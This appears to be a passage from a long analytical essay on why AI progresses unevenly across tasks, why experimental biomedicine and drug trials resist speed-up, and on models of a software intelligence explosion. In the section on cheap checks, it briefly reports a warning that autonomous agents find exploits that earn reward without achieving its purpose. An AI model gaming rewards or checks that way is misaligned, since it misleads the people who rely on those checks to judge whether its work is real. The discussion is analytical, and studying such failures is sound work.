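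METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. In January, Cotra had forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

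The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different set of tasks, although it used human times estimated by an AI model.

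Even a reliable doubling time doesn't mean ability grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the estimates were also based on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's suite then had only 14 tasks.

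Newer figures for other domains are mostly test scores. In 2025 the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, according to Epoch AI, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model. The two versions of the test aren't comparable, but AI computer use has clearly progressed beyond two-minute tasks. Mathematics is still ahead. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, which leaves almost no room for a later model to improve.

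### Why cheap checks help

The leading explanation for these differences is that AI improves faster at tasks whose results are easier to check. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily its result can be verified. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A sudoku takes a lot of trial and error to solve, but checking a finished grid takes a moment. An essay can be the opposite, since checking every fact may take longer than writing the text.

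Wei names five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking one answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the true quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

"Proportional" is too exact, because nobody has a unit for how verifiable a task is. The conditions are still useful because people can change them. For example, writing down the answer makes a mathematics problem easy to check, and writing a thorough set of tests does the same for a programming task.

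Quick, easy checks help most directly in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model to make the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely, and moves on to the next problem.

This takes an enormous number of checks. Suppose training involves a million attempts. A test program that checks each one in a second would finish in about 17 minutes on a thousand computers. Experts who need an hour for each would take about 500 working years in total and, at $100 an hour, cost $100 million. A company can pay experts to judge a small sample and train a second model to imitate them, but the quality of the training then depends on how well that model imitates the experts.

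Even rare errors in the check can do a lot of damage when most attempts are wrong. Suppose 1% of the attempts at a hard problem are right, and the checker passes all of those but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it passes 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so training rewards errors about as often as successes. The wrong answers that pass may not be random either. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) warns that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding exploits that earn a reward without achieving the reward's purpose.

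Ranking attempts matters because a model may fail every attempt at a difficult problem. If the checker only marks attempts as pass or fail, they all get the same score, so training can't favor the better ones. A checker that measures something by degree, such as how fast a program runs, can still reward the best of them.

An easy check also helps after training, while the model is working on a task. The model can produce many answers and keep one that passes, and it can correct mistakes before they spread. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right. Its chance of getting all 100 steps of a task right is 37%. If it can check each step perfectly and retry a failed step once, with an independent 99% chance of success, that rises to 99%. Real retries are less independent, but checking is one reason a model can work through long programming tasks when it can run its code at every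 stage.

### Mathematics, physics and software proofs

The most striking results of 2026 fit this explanation. In September, for example, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent. No team of mathematicians could have read all the agents' work, but a computer could check the finished proof.

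The check doesn't show where the idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The case is better evidence that AI can carry out an enormous proof quickly than that it can choose the approach on its own. The year's other results, including those in linear programming and an OpenAI model's disproof in May of a central conjecture in geometry, don't depend on this one. The conjecture concerns the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's *Milestone* page describes as 80 years old.

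Physics calculations come close to meeting Wei's conditions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics with definite final answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model exposed. At this level the model can be more reliable than the answer key, so checking its answers more accurately requires better experts or a different kind of check.

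Formal proofs make software easier to check. Reviewers can read a program for weeks and still miss a security flaw, but a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof that the program has a stated property. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Proving the security of a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had earlier taken 20 person-years, but the kernel and the libraries are too different to calculate a speed-up from these figures.

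A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and a proof checker can't determine which properties are worth proving. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't show what happens with larger inputs or whether the library does what its users want.

### Work that only experts can judge

Research judgement is much harder to check. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing gives 50%, so the model was about a third of the way from guessing to human performance.

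That 60% may overstate the model's ability, since someone who flipped a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score at least that high about one time in 26, and this was the best of several models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. The rerun had too few pairs to establish that the newer models are worse judges, but it gives no sign that a season of rapid progress in mathematics made them better. The test is also hard for people, whose choices differed from the experts' labels almost a quarter of the time.

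METR's November update included similar work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

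Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, however, were rated "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models can evidently improve at work that is hard to check, perhaps because some skills carry over from work that is easy to check. Nobody can yet give a reliable doubling time for that improvement. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, since every data point requires an expert's time. Progress on these tasks may therefore look slow partly because there are few measurements of it.

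### Other explanations

Models may be good at programming and mathematics simply because they have had plenty of suitable examples to learn from. The amount of text can't be the whole reason, since libraries and the internet are also full of philosophy, and models still score philosophical arguments worse than people do. But philosophy books rarely come with reliable marks for each argument, so the right kind of data may be scarce even where data in general are plentiful. Progress in driving was the slowest in METR's comparison despite the large amount of data from Tesla's cars, but a driving system is not a general AI model.

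Commercial effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. AI companies sell coding tools, so they train heavily for programming, and *How to game the METR plot* raises the concern that companies target the kinds of task in METR's suite. Pure mathematics earns them little directly, which suggests money isn't the only motive, though a famous proof is good publicity. The effect of commercial effort is also hard to separate from the effect of how easily answers can be checked, because companies put more effort into tasks where reinforcement learning is likely to work.

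A better test compares tasks that need similar judgement but differ in how that judgement can be checked. The TASTE models had to judge research proposals without seeing any results. In TasteVal, another 2026 test, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and saw the results, and it used computing power more efficiently than human experts did. Both tests concern judgement in AI research, so commercial interest alone is unlikely to explain the difference in performance. The tests also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

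Benchmarks may exaggerate progress. Test designers prefer tasks that a program can score, and METR noted in 2025 that such tasks are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes the published horizons a poor guide to real work. Extrapolating METR's trend to September 2026, Naam estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that OpenAI found in its own employees' work, and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

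The ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability, not from METR's measurements, and some of the tasks inside the companies may have been impossible for anyone. Other tests support the same conclusion, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program tests it. Code can pass automated tests and still be impossible for colleagues to maintain.

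This selection affects how far programming and mathematics lead, but it doesn't explain why models do so well on tasks that programs can score. Wei's explanation does, but it is also incomplete. Counting the objects in a picture is trivial to check, yet February's *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists it among the weaknesses of leading AI systems.

The same unevenness appears within programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its agents perform on the company's own research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a training run, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A programmer can test inference code by running it, but a thorough test may need expensive hardware, or the work may depend on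 knowledge of OpenAI's systems that no test supplies. A forecaster should therefore consider the particular task, including the parts that users care about, and not only whether it counts as "coding".

### When larger models don't do better

Performance on single tasks can also change irregularly as models grow. Developers can predict quite accurately how much a larger model will improve at its basic training task, which is predicting the next word of a text. Checking those answers takes almost no work, since the text already contains the next word. Developers' predictions of how much the model will improve at tasks people want done are much less reliable.

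*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for many such tasks. Only 39% showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the others, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the pattern. The models were much smaller than today's, so the 39% isn't an estimate for current systems, but the results show that an overall trend may not hold for a particular task.

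Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern researchers call "inverse scaling". *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 examples collected through a public contest. In one, the model has to finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word. When told to end "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" with "heavy" instead, a larger model is more likely to write "fonder" because it has learned the saying better. The large protein models that gave natural amino acids too much probability had a similar fault.

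Inverse scaling doesn't always last. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same 11 tasks. Scores still fell steadily with size on only four tasks, while on six they fell at first and then recovered. For most of the tasks, extrapolating from small models would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling.

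Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning usually helps. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, and some models became more distracted by those details the longer they reasoned. Longer reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answer, which would at least reveal the error.

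## What keeps experimental science slow when analysis gets faster?

Experimental science stays slow because researchers have to test their ideas in the physical world, where cells take days to multiply and a disease can take years to progress. AI speeds up the reading, programming and writing around an experiment far more than the experiment itself. Biomedicine is a good example because its projects combine a lot of analysis with laboratory work, approvals and waiting.

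### Nine tasks in a biomedical project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide a project into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, getting ethics approval, running the experiment, analysing the data, interpreting the results, writing a paper and publishing it. They classify running the experiment as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive. From 20 speed-up factors in 16 publications, they estimated that the AI of the time could make both kinds of task about twice as fast. Future systems that need little or no supervision might reach speed-ups of 25 times for physical tasks and 100 times for cognitive ones.

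The twofold estimate is dated, because it rests partly on GitHub's own figure for its coding assistant, and today's agents can finish much longer programming tasks. The ceilings are less dated because they concern future systems, but the evidence for them is weak. One of the physical figures, about 100 times, comes from an anecdote about a doctoral student who used a robotic platform to repeat years of earlier work in a week. Another, 90 times, comes from the internal data of a company that runs a remotely operated laboratory. A protein-engineering system would reach a speedup of 15 to 50 times only in the best case, if it ran non-stop. Its actual project took six months, compared with six to twelve by the usual route.

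The reported speedups also measure different things. The AI system BioResearcher took about eight hours to complete a computer-based research cycle that normally takes 7 to 14 weeks. The review lists this as 150 to 300 times faster, which counts every hour in those weeks, including nights and weekends. That figure is useful to someone waiting for the result. Someone paying for the work would care more about hours of labour, and a person working 40 hours a week would put in 280 to 560 hours, which is 35 to 70 times as many as BioResearcher took.

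An automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist who needs half a day for each would take 344 days, so the system was roughly 40 times faster. But it handled 16 samples at once. If it ran day and night at full capacity, each batch took about four and a half hours, close to the chemist's half day. The system gave the laboratory many more results per week without producing any single result much sooner.

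Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the ceilings with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question on experimental design thought the ceiling was too high, as did seven of the eight for running experiments and for forming hypotheses. They were more optimistic about paperwork. Four of eight found a hundredfold gain plausible for writing papers, and four of seven did for ethics approval. Eight people are too few to establish much, especially about systems that don't exist yet.

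I would expect even the paperwork gains to be hard to get, because most of the time goes on waiting.

Ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer typically spends only about six hours on a review. AI could do those six hours of work in minutes, but the rest of the 17 weeks would remain unless journals changed how they operate. All eight researchers rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

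### What a fixed wait does to the total

Hebenstreit and colleagues add a term for biological processes that nobody can hurry:

Total time = compressible time / speed-up factor + fixed time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work, 9 months of compressible laboratory work and 3 months of fixed waiting. If the cognitive and laboratory work both reach their maximum speedup, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain, and the waiting makes up 83% of that time.

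Many projects involve more waiting than that. Suppose thinking takes 40% of the time, laboratory work 40% and fixed waiting 20%. If thinking reaches its ceiling of 100 times faster and laboratory work its ceiling of 25 times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.4/100 + 0.4/25 + 0.2) = 1/0.22, or about 4.5.

| Thinking | Laboratory work | Waiting | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
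| 2 times faster | 2 times faster | Unchanged | 1.67 times faster |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.66 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 25 times faster | Unchanged | 4.5 times faster |
| Instant | Instant | Unchanged | 5 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 25 times faster | Halved | 8.3 times faster |

Speeding up thinking a hundredfold helps no more than doubling the speed of both thinking and laboratory work. Once AI and robots have sped up a project nearly as much as they can, halving the waiting time helps far more than any further improvement in either.

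Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that simulations will replace some experiments, because they considered its effect too hard to predict.

In the LessWrong post *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (November 2026) asks what would happen to biology if regulation or a technical plateau stopped AI from advancing in kind. TsviBT calls such AI "current-shape AI". The term includes systems that are faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable than today's, or trained on extra material such as robotics simulations, but not systems with significantly new designs. TsviBT separates tasks that might go 10 or 100 times faster, or more, from tasks that would speed up only a bit, such as novel experiment design and conceptual understanding.

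That matches the eight researchers' doubts about experimental design and hypotheses. A better model could overturn both judgements, since they depend on AI's present weaknesses, but it would not make cells grow faster.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Surveys suggest that faster analysis is already moving the delay to later stages of research. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with about 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. In a 40-hour week, that means doing the same work in about 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times.

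*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. According to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 251 of them also answered a survey and said that AI made them almost twice as fast at research tasks. This speedup is larger than the previous result but covers only research tasks. The two results are compatible because doubling the speed of about a third of a scientist's work makes the whole week's work go about 1.2 times faster.

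Both surveys rely on people's own estimates of what they save, and both come from companies that sell AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent AI users. The people in OpenAI's study had signed up for an AI plan, so they were not a random sample either.

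About 44% of the scientists in the Google survey said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of those hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. A longer backlog could therefore mean that AI produces good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, or that it produces more ideas that are not worth testing. About half of the respondents also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

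Checking AI's output uses up some of the time saved. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps just over five. In OpenAI's survey, about 45% of respondents said that time spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value to them.

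How scientists check a model's output depends on the field. In physical fields, as Gamble points out, checking it means doing the experiment. A biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function, for example, has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

### What Co-Scientist did and did not shorten

The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. They concluded that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. In 2024, before the team had published this answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist returned five explanations within two days, with the team's ranked first.

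Co-Scientist supplied only the hypothesis, while the decade of work included the experiments that established the answer, so the system did not do a decade of work in two days. Penadés could recognise the hypothesis as correct because his team had already tested it. A laboratory with the same five explanations would still have needed experiments to choose among them, though it might well have avoided years of following worse ideas.

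A second case included a new laboratory test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates from his own reading and expertise, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration.

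The result is encouraging but small. Two of the five drugs worked, and three picks made at random would include both 30% of the time. A drug that works on liver cells in a dish may also fail in patients. Google DeepMind chose both cases to illustrate its own product, so they don't show how often Co-Scientist's suggestions fail.

People make similar claims about rival systems. Kosmos, from the nonprofit research laboratory FutureHouse, supposedly does six months of research in a day. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that this figure comes from early users' estimates.

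Google DeepMind's own staff don't claim that AI agents have sped up science as a whole. They call them "conjecture machines" that make ideas easy to generate while testing stays slow and costly, and they think the gap is widening in most disciplines. Even a small error can be expensive at the testing stage. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole output, and finding it may take a scientist with deep expertise.

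AI can still get more out of a fixed number of tests by choosing them better. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten is right. Generating ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality would still leave it with one discovery a year. If AI could pick hypotheses with a three in ten chance of being right, the same ten tests would yield three discoveries on average.

Protein design offers some evidence of this kind of gain. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, and succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. At the midpoints of these ranges, a laboratory that wants ten working binders would have to make about 35 designs instead of 80. The design work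 used to take a specialist weeks or months per target. Drug developers still have to test much more than binding, including safety, and those tests come later.

### Automated laboratories

If testing is the bottleneck, the obvious response is to automate it. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and AI uses the results to choose the next ones. Much of the speed comes from working long hours and testing many samples. A machine that runs all week works 168 hours, 4.2 times a person's 40, even if it does each step no faster.

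Some physical steps can be shortened. One materials laboratory reportedly sinters powders (fuses them into a solid with heat) in ten minutes instead of two to six hours. Biology offers fewer such chances. If a cell line divides once a day, it takes ten days to turn one cell into about a thousand. Growing a thousand dishes in parallel gives more results, but they still take ten days. If three of these experiments must run in sequence because each depends on the previous result, they take 30 days. AI could shorten the series by designing one large experiment that answers all three questions, but researchers often don't know what to ask next until they have seen a result.

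Automated laboratories also handle only some kinds of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly do certain chemistry experiments and that animal work is much harder to automate. Hebenstreit and colleagues found reports that remote laboratories are hard to troubleshoot and leave less room for exploration, which especially hinders academics who often change direction. A small project may also never recover the high set-up cost, which a laboratory can spread over thousands of runs if it repeats the same procedure.

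Public money may give more scientists access to automated facilities. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them, and Google DeepMind recommends that governments build shared centres that outside scientists can book. More capacity would shorten the queue for experiments but do little to reduce the time each biological process takes, a limit that Google DeepMind also acknowledges.

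### Why drug trials take years

Clinical trials involve some of the longest waits in biomedicine. A drug usually goes through three phases: a small trial that mainly tests safety, a larger one that looks for signs that the drug works, and a still larger one that compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Each phase needs approval, hospitals and willing patients. AI can help with documents, recruitment and data, but doctors still have to treat the patients and wait for the results.

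Many trials count bad events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The hazard ratio, HR, is the rate of those events among treated patients divided by the rate among the others. At a hazard ratio of 0.8, treated patients die at 80% of the normal rate. A trial with two equal groups needs about this many events in total:

Events = 4(z_a + z_b)² / (ln HR)²

Here ln is the natural logarithm, z_a depends on the risk of a false positive the researchers accept (1.96 for the usual 5%), and z_b depends on the chance they want of detecting a real effect (0.84 for 80%). With these values, the top of the fraction is about 31.4. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 then needs about 630 events, while one with a hazard ratio of 0.5 needs about 65.

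How long that takes depends on how often the events happen. The next table assumes a trial of 1,000 patients who all join on the first day. Half of them get the drug, and death rates are constant over time.

| Deaths per 100 patient-years without the drug | Time needed if HR = 0.8 | Time needed if HR = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 years | 2 months |
| 10 | 11 years | 11 months |
| 1 | 111 years | 9 years |

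A much better drug can shorten its trial from 11 years to 11 months. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* criticises Amodei for conflating a trial's chance of success, which depends on the drug, with how quickly the trial can be run. The distinction is useful because a good drug doesn't make it any faster to recruit patients or open hospital sites. But a trial of a more powerful drug needs fewer events to show that the drug works, so AI that finds such drugs would speed up some trials without changing how anyone runs them.

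Researchers can also enrol more people. With 10,000 patients instead of 1,000, the 11-year trial would reach 630 deaths in about nine months. But recruiting 10,000 patients at 200 a month would take more than four years, and a rare disease may not have that many patients.

Trials are harder to shorten when the disease progresses slowly. At one death per 100 patient-years, testing even a drug that halves the death rate takes nine years with 1,000 patients. Asimov Press adds that the high cost of trials deters investment in chronic diseases whose trials need many participants, even those with good laboratory models, such as osteoporosis.

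Testing a drug's safety also takes a minimum amount of time. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 patients, so a large trial can catch it quickly. But a harm that appears only after five years of treatment won't show up in a six-month trial, however many patients enroll. Regulators can approve the drug sooner and keep monitoring the people who take it, but they then have to decide how much risk of late harm to accept, and AI doesn't remove that risk.

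Regulators sometimes accept an early sign that a treatment works, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting for survival data. This could save years if the sign reliably predicted what happens to patients, but biologists often don't know whether it does. AI might find better signs, although researchers would need long-term patient records to confirm them.

### AI-designed drugs so far

The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, designed to treat pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that its developer, Insilico Medicine, took 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, instead of at least five to six years. In 2025, Insilico published results from a 12-week trial in 71 patients. Those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres in lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. These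 results justify a larger trial but don't yet prove that the drug works, because each of the four groups had fewer than 20 patients.

In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), David Shaywitz describes a review in which he, Andreas Bender and others called evidence of AI's clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at different stages of drug development. Raising the success rate in clinical trials had the greatest effect, especially around Phase II, where researchers first look for real evidence that a drug works. Much AI work goes into an earlier stage, finding molecules that bind to a target, because the data there are plentiful.

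A made-up example shows why success rates matter. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including four before trials begin, and that 50% of drugs pass Phase I, 30% pass Phase II and 60% pass Phase III. Then 9% pass all three, so a company must start trials of about 11 drugs for each one that succeeds. Halving the time before trials cuts development to ten years, which makes it 1.2 times as fast. Doubling the Phase II pass rate to 60% doesn't shorten the 12 years, but it cuts the number of drugs needed for each success from about 11 to between five and six.

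Shaywitz attributes AI's slow progress in improving trial success to the kind of data available. Drug developers have nothing as informative as AlphaFold's training data, because a drug's effect on one type of cell at one dose may reveal little about its effect in a patient. The same experiment can also give different results in another laboratory. Asimov Press describes a circular problem in which AI needs rich data from people to design better drugs, but those data come mostly from trials, particularly small early ones. Cheaper early trials might therefore improve AI drug design more than a larger model would.

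The record so far is also weak evidence about today's AI, because a drug designed with a 2026 model has not had time to finish trials. Phase II results will be the earliest strong evidence. If the normal pass rate is 30% and AI-designed drugs are no better, 12 or more of the next 20 would pass only about one time in 200. However, companies might have chosen easier diseases, so a fair comparison would need to match AI-designed drugs with others for similar conditions.

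### A century of biology in a decade?

Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is the best-known case for a large speed-up. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in the five to ten years after what he calls powerful AI arrives. He observes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. This suggests that skill matters more than luck, so many highly skilled AI researchers could make such discoveries much more often.

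Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei's list of the main challenges: data, the speed of the physical world and the intrinsic complexity of biology. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He argues that much of the delay in trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work, which agrees with the formula for the number of events a trial needs.

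Amodei's forecast amounts to roughly a tenfold speed-up across biology and medicine. Hebenstreit and colleagues reach that figure only for a project in which fixed waiting takes up 8% of the time, and only with task speed-up ceilings that most of their experts thought too high for the central scientific tasks. If fixed waiting takes up 20%, the project can go at most five times faster. For the forecast to hold, AI would therefore have to change which experiments biologists run, through better choices, new measuring tools or simulations that replace some of the work. New methods such as the recent AlphaFold have done this before, but nobody has shown that it can happen throughout biology within a decade. *Levers for Biological Progress* concludes that even for research on cells, leaving aside animals and patients, the forecast would require much faster experiments and better data.

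Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of AI methods, the building of applications, and the spread of those applications through the economy, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis that a long causal chain lies between a more capable model and its effects on society, and that many of the limits are outside the AI system. They think this would remain true even if AI learned to improve itself. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, Narayanan and Kapoor consider their scenario the median outcome, which leaves room for faster change.

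*Lab vs. Life* explains that self-driving cars took so long partly because developers needed field trials to collect data for the next version of the software. Drug development has the same loop, but its trials involve patients, and each round of data takes much longer to collect.

Survey evidence partly contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues use AI every day, four years after ChatGPT came out. Individual researchers have adopted it quickly, even allowing for a sample that may favour AI users. Progress slows later, when researchers' ideas reach laboratories, hospitals and regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing about treatments than about research tools.

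Amodei and his critics could both be right, because AI could speed up discoveries much more than treatments. It might help biologists find the causes of ten diseases in the time they once needed for one, while patients still wait years for drugs to pass trials. Anyone who predicts a tenfold speed-up in medicine should say whether they mean discoveries or treatments.

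## Could a shortage of computing power hold back AI research done by AI?

Experiments in AI research run on computer chips rather than on cells or patients, so compute is the resource most likely to run short. If AI systems took over all the thinking at a company that could get no more chips, the shortage would probably slow them at some point. Researchers disagree about whether that point would come when progress had become twice as fast, thirty times as fast or much faster still, and the best data so far support opposite answers depending on how one models an experiment.

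### The loop

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, even though the stock of chips stays fixed. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better AI does more research, which leads to still better AI. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the loop speeds up only if research labour grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

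Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

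| Papers needed for each doubling | Months needed for each doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress stays steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up |

In the last row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only eight months in total, and the toy model then reaches infinite efficiency. Real software would hit physical limits first, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

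Economists summarise the balance in a single number, r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of the software takes this many times as long as the one before:

Time ratio = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is higher and slows down if it is lower, but even slowing progress could bring a year of very rapid change. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year before progress becomes very slow. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

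To estimate r, researchers divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also collect other central estimates, which run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures miss some improvements, such as entirely new abilities. Then they lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical figures come from years when researchers kept getting more compute. That final range is almost evenly spread around the threshold, so it gives little indication of which way the loop would go. The adjustments are also judgements, and each is about as large as the difference between a value of r that implies a fizzle and one that implies an explosion.

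### How much credit does compute deserve?

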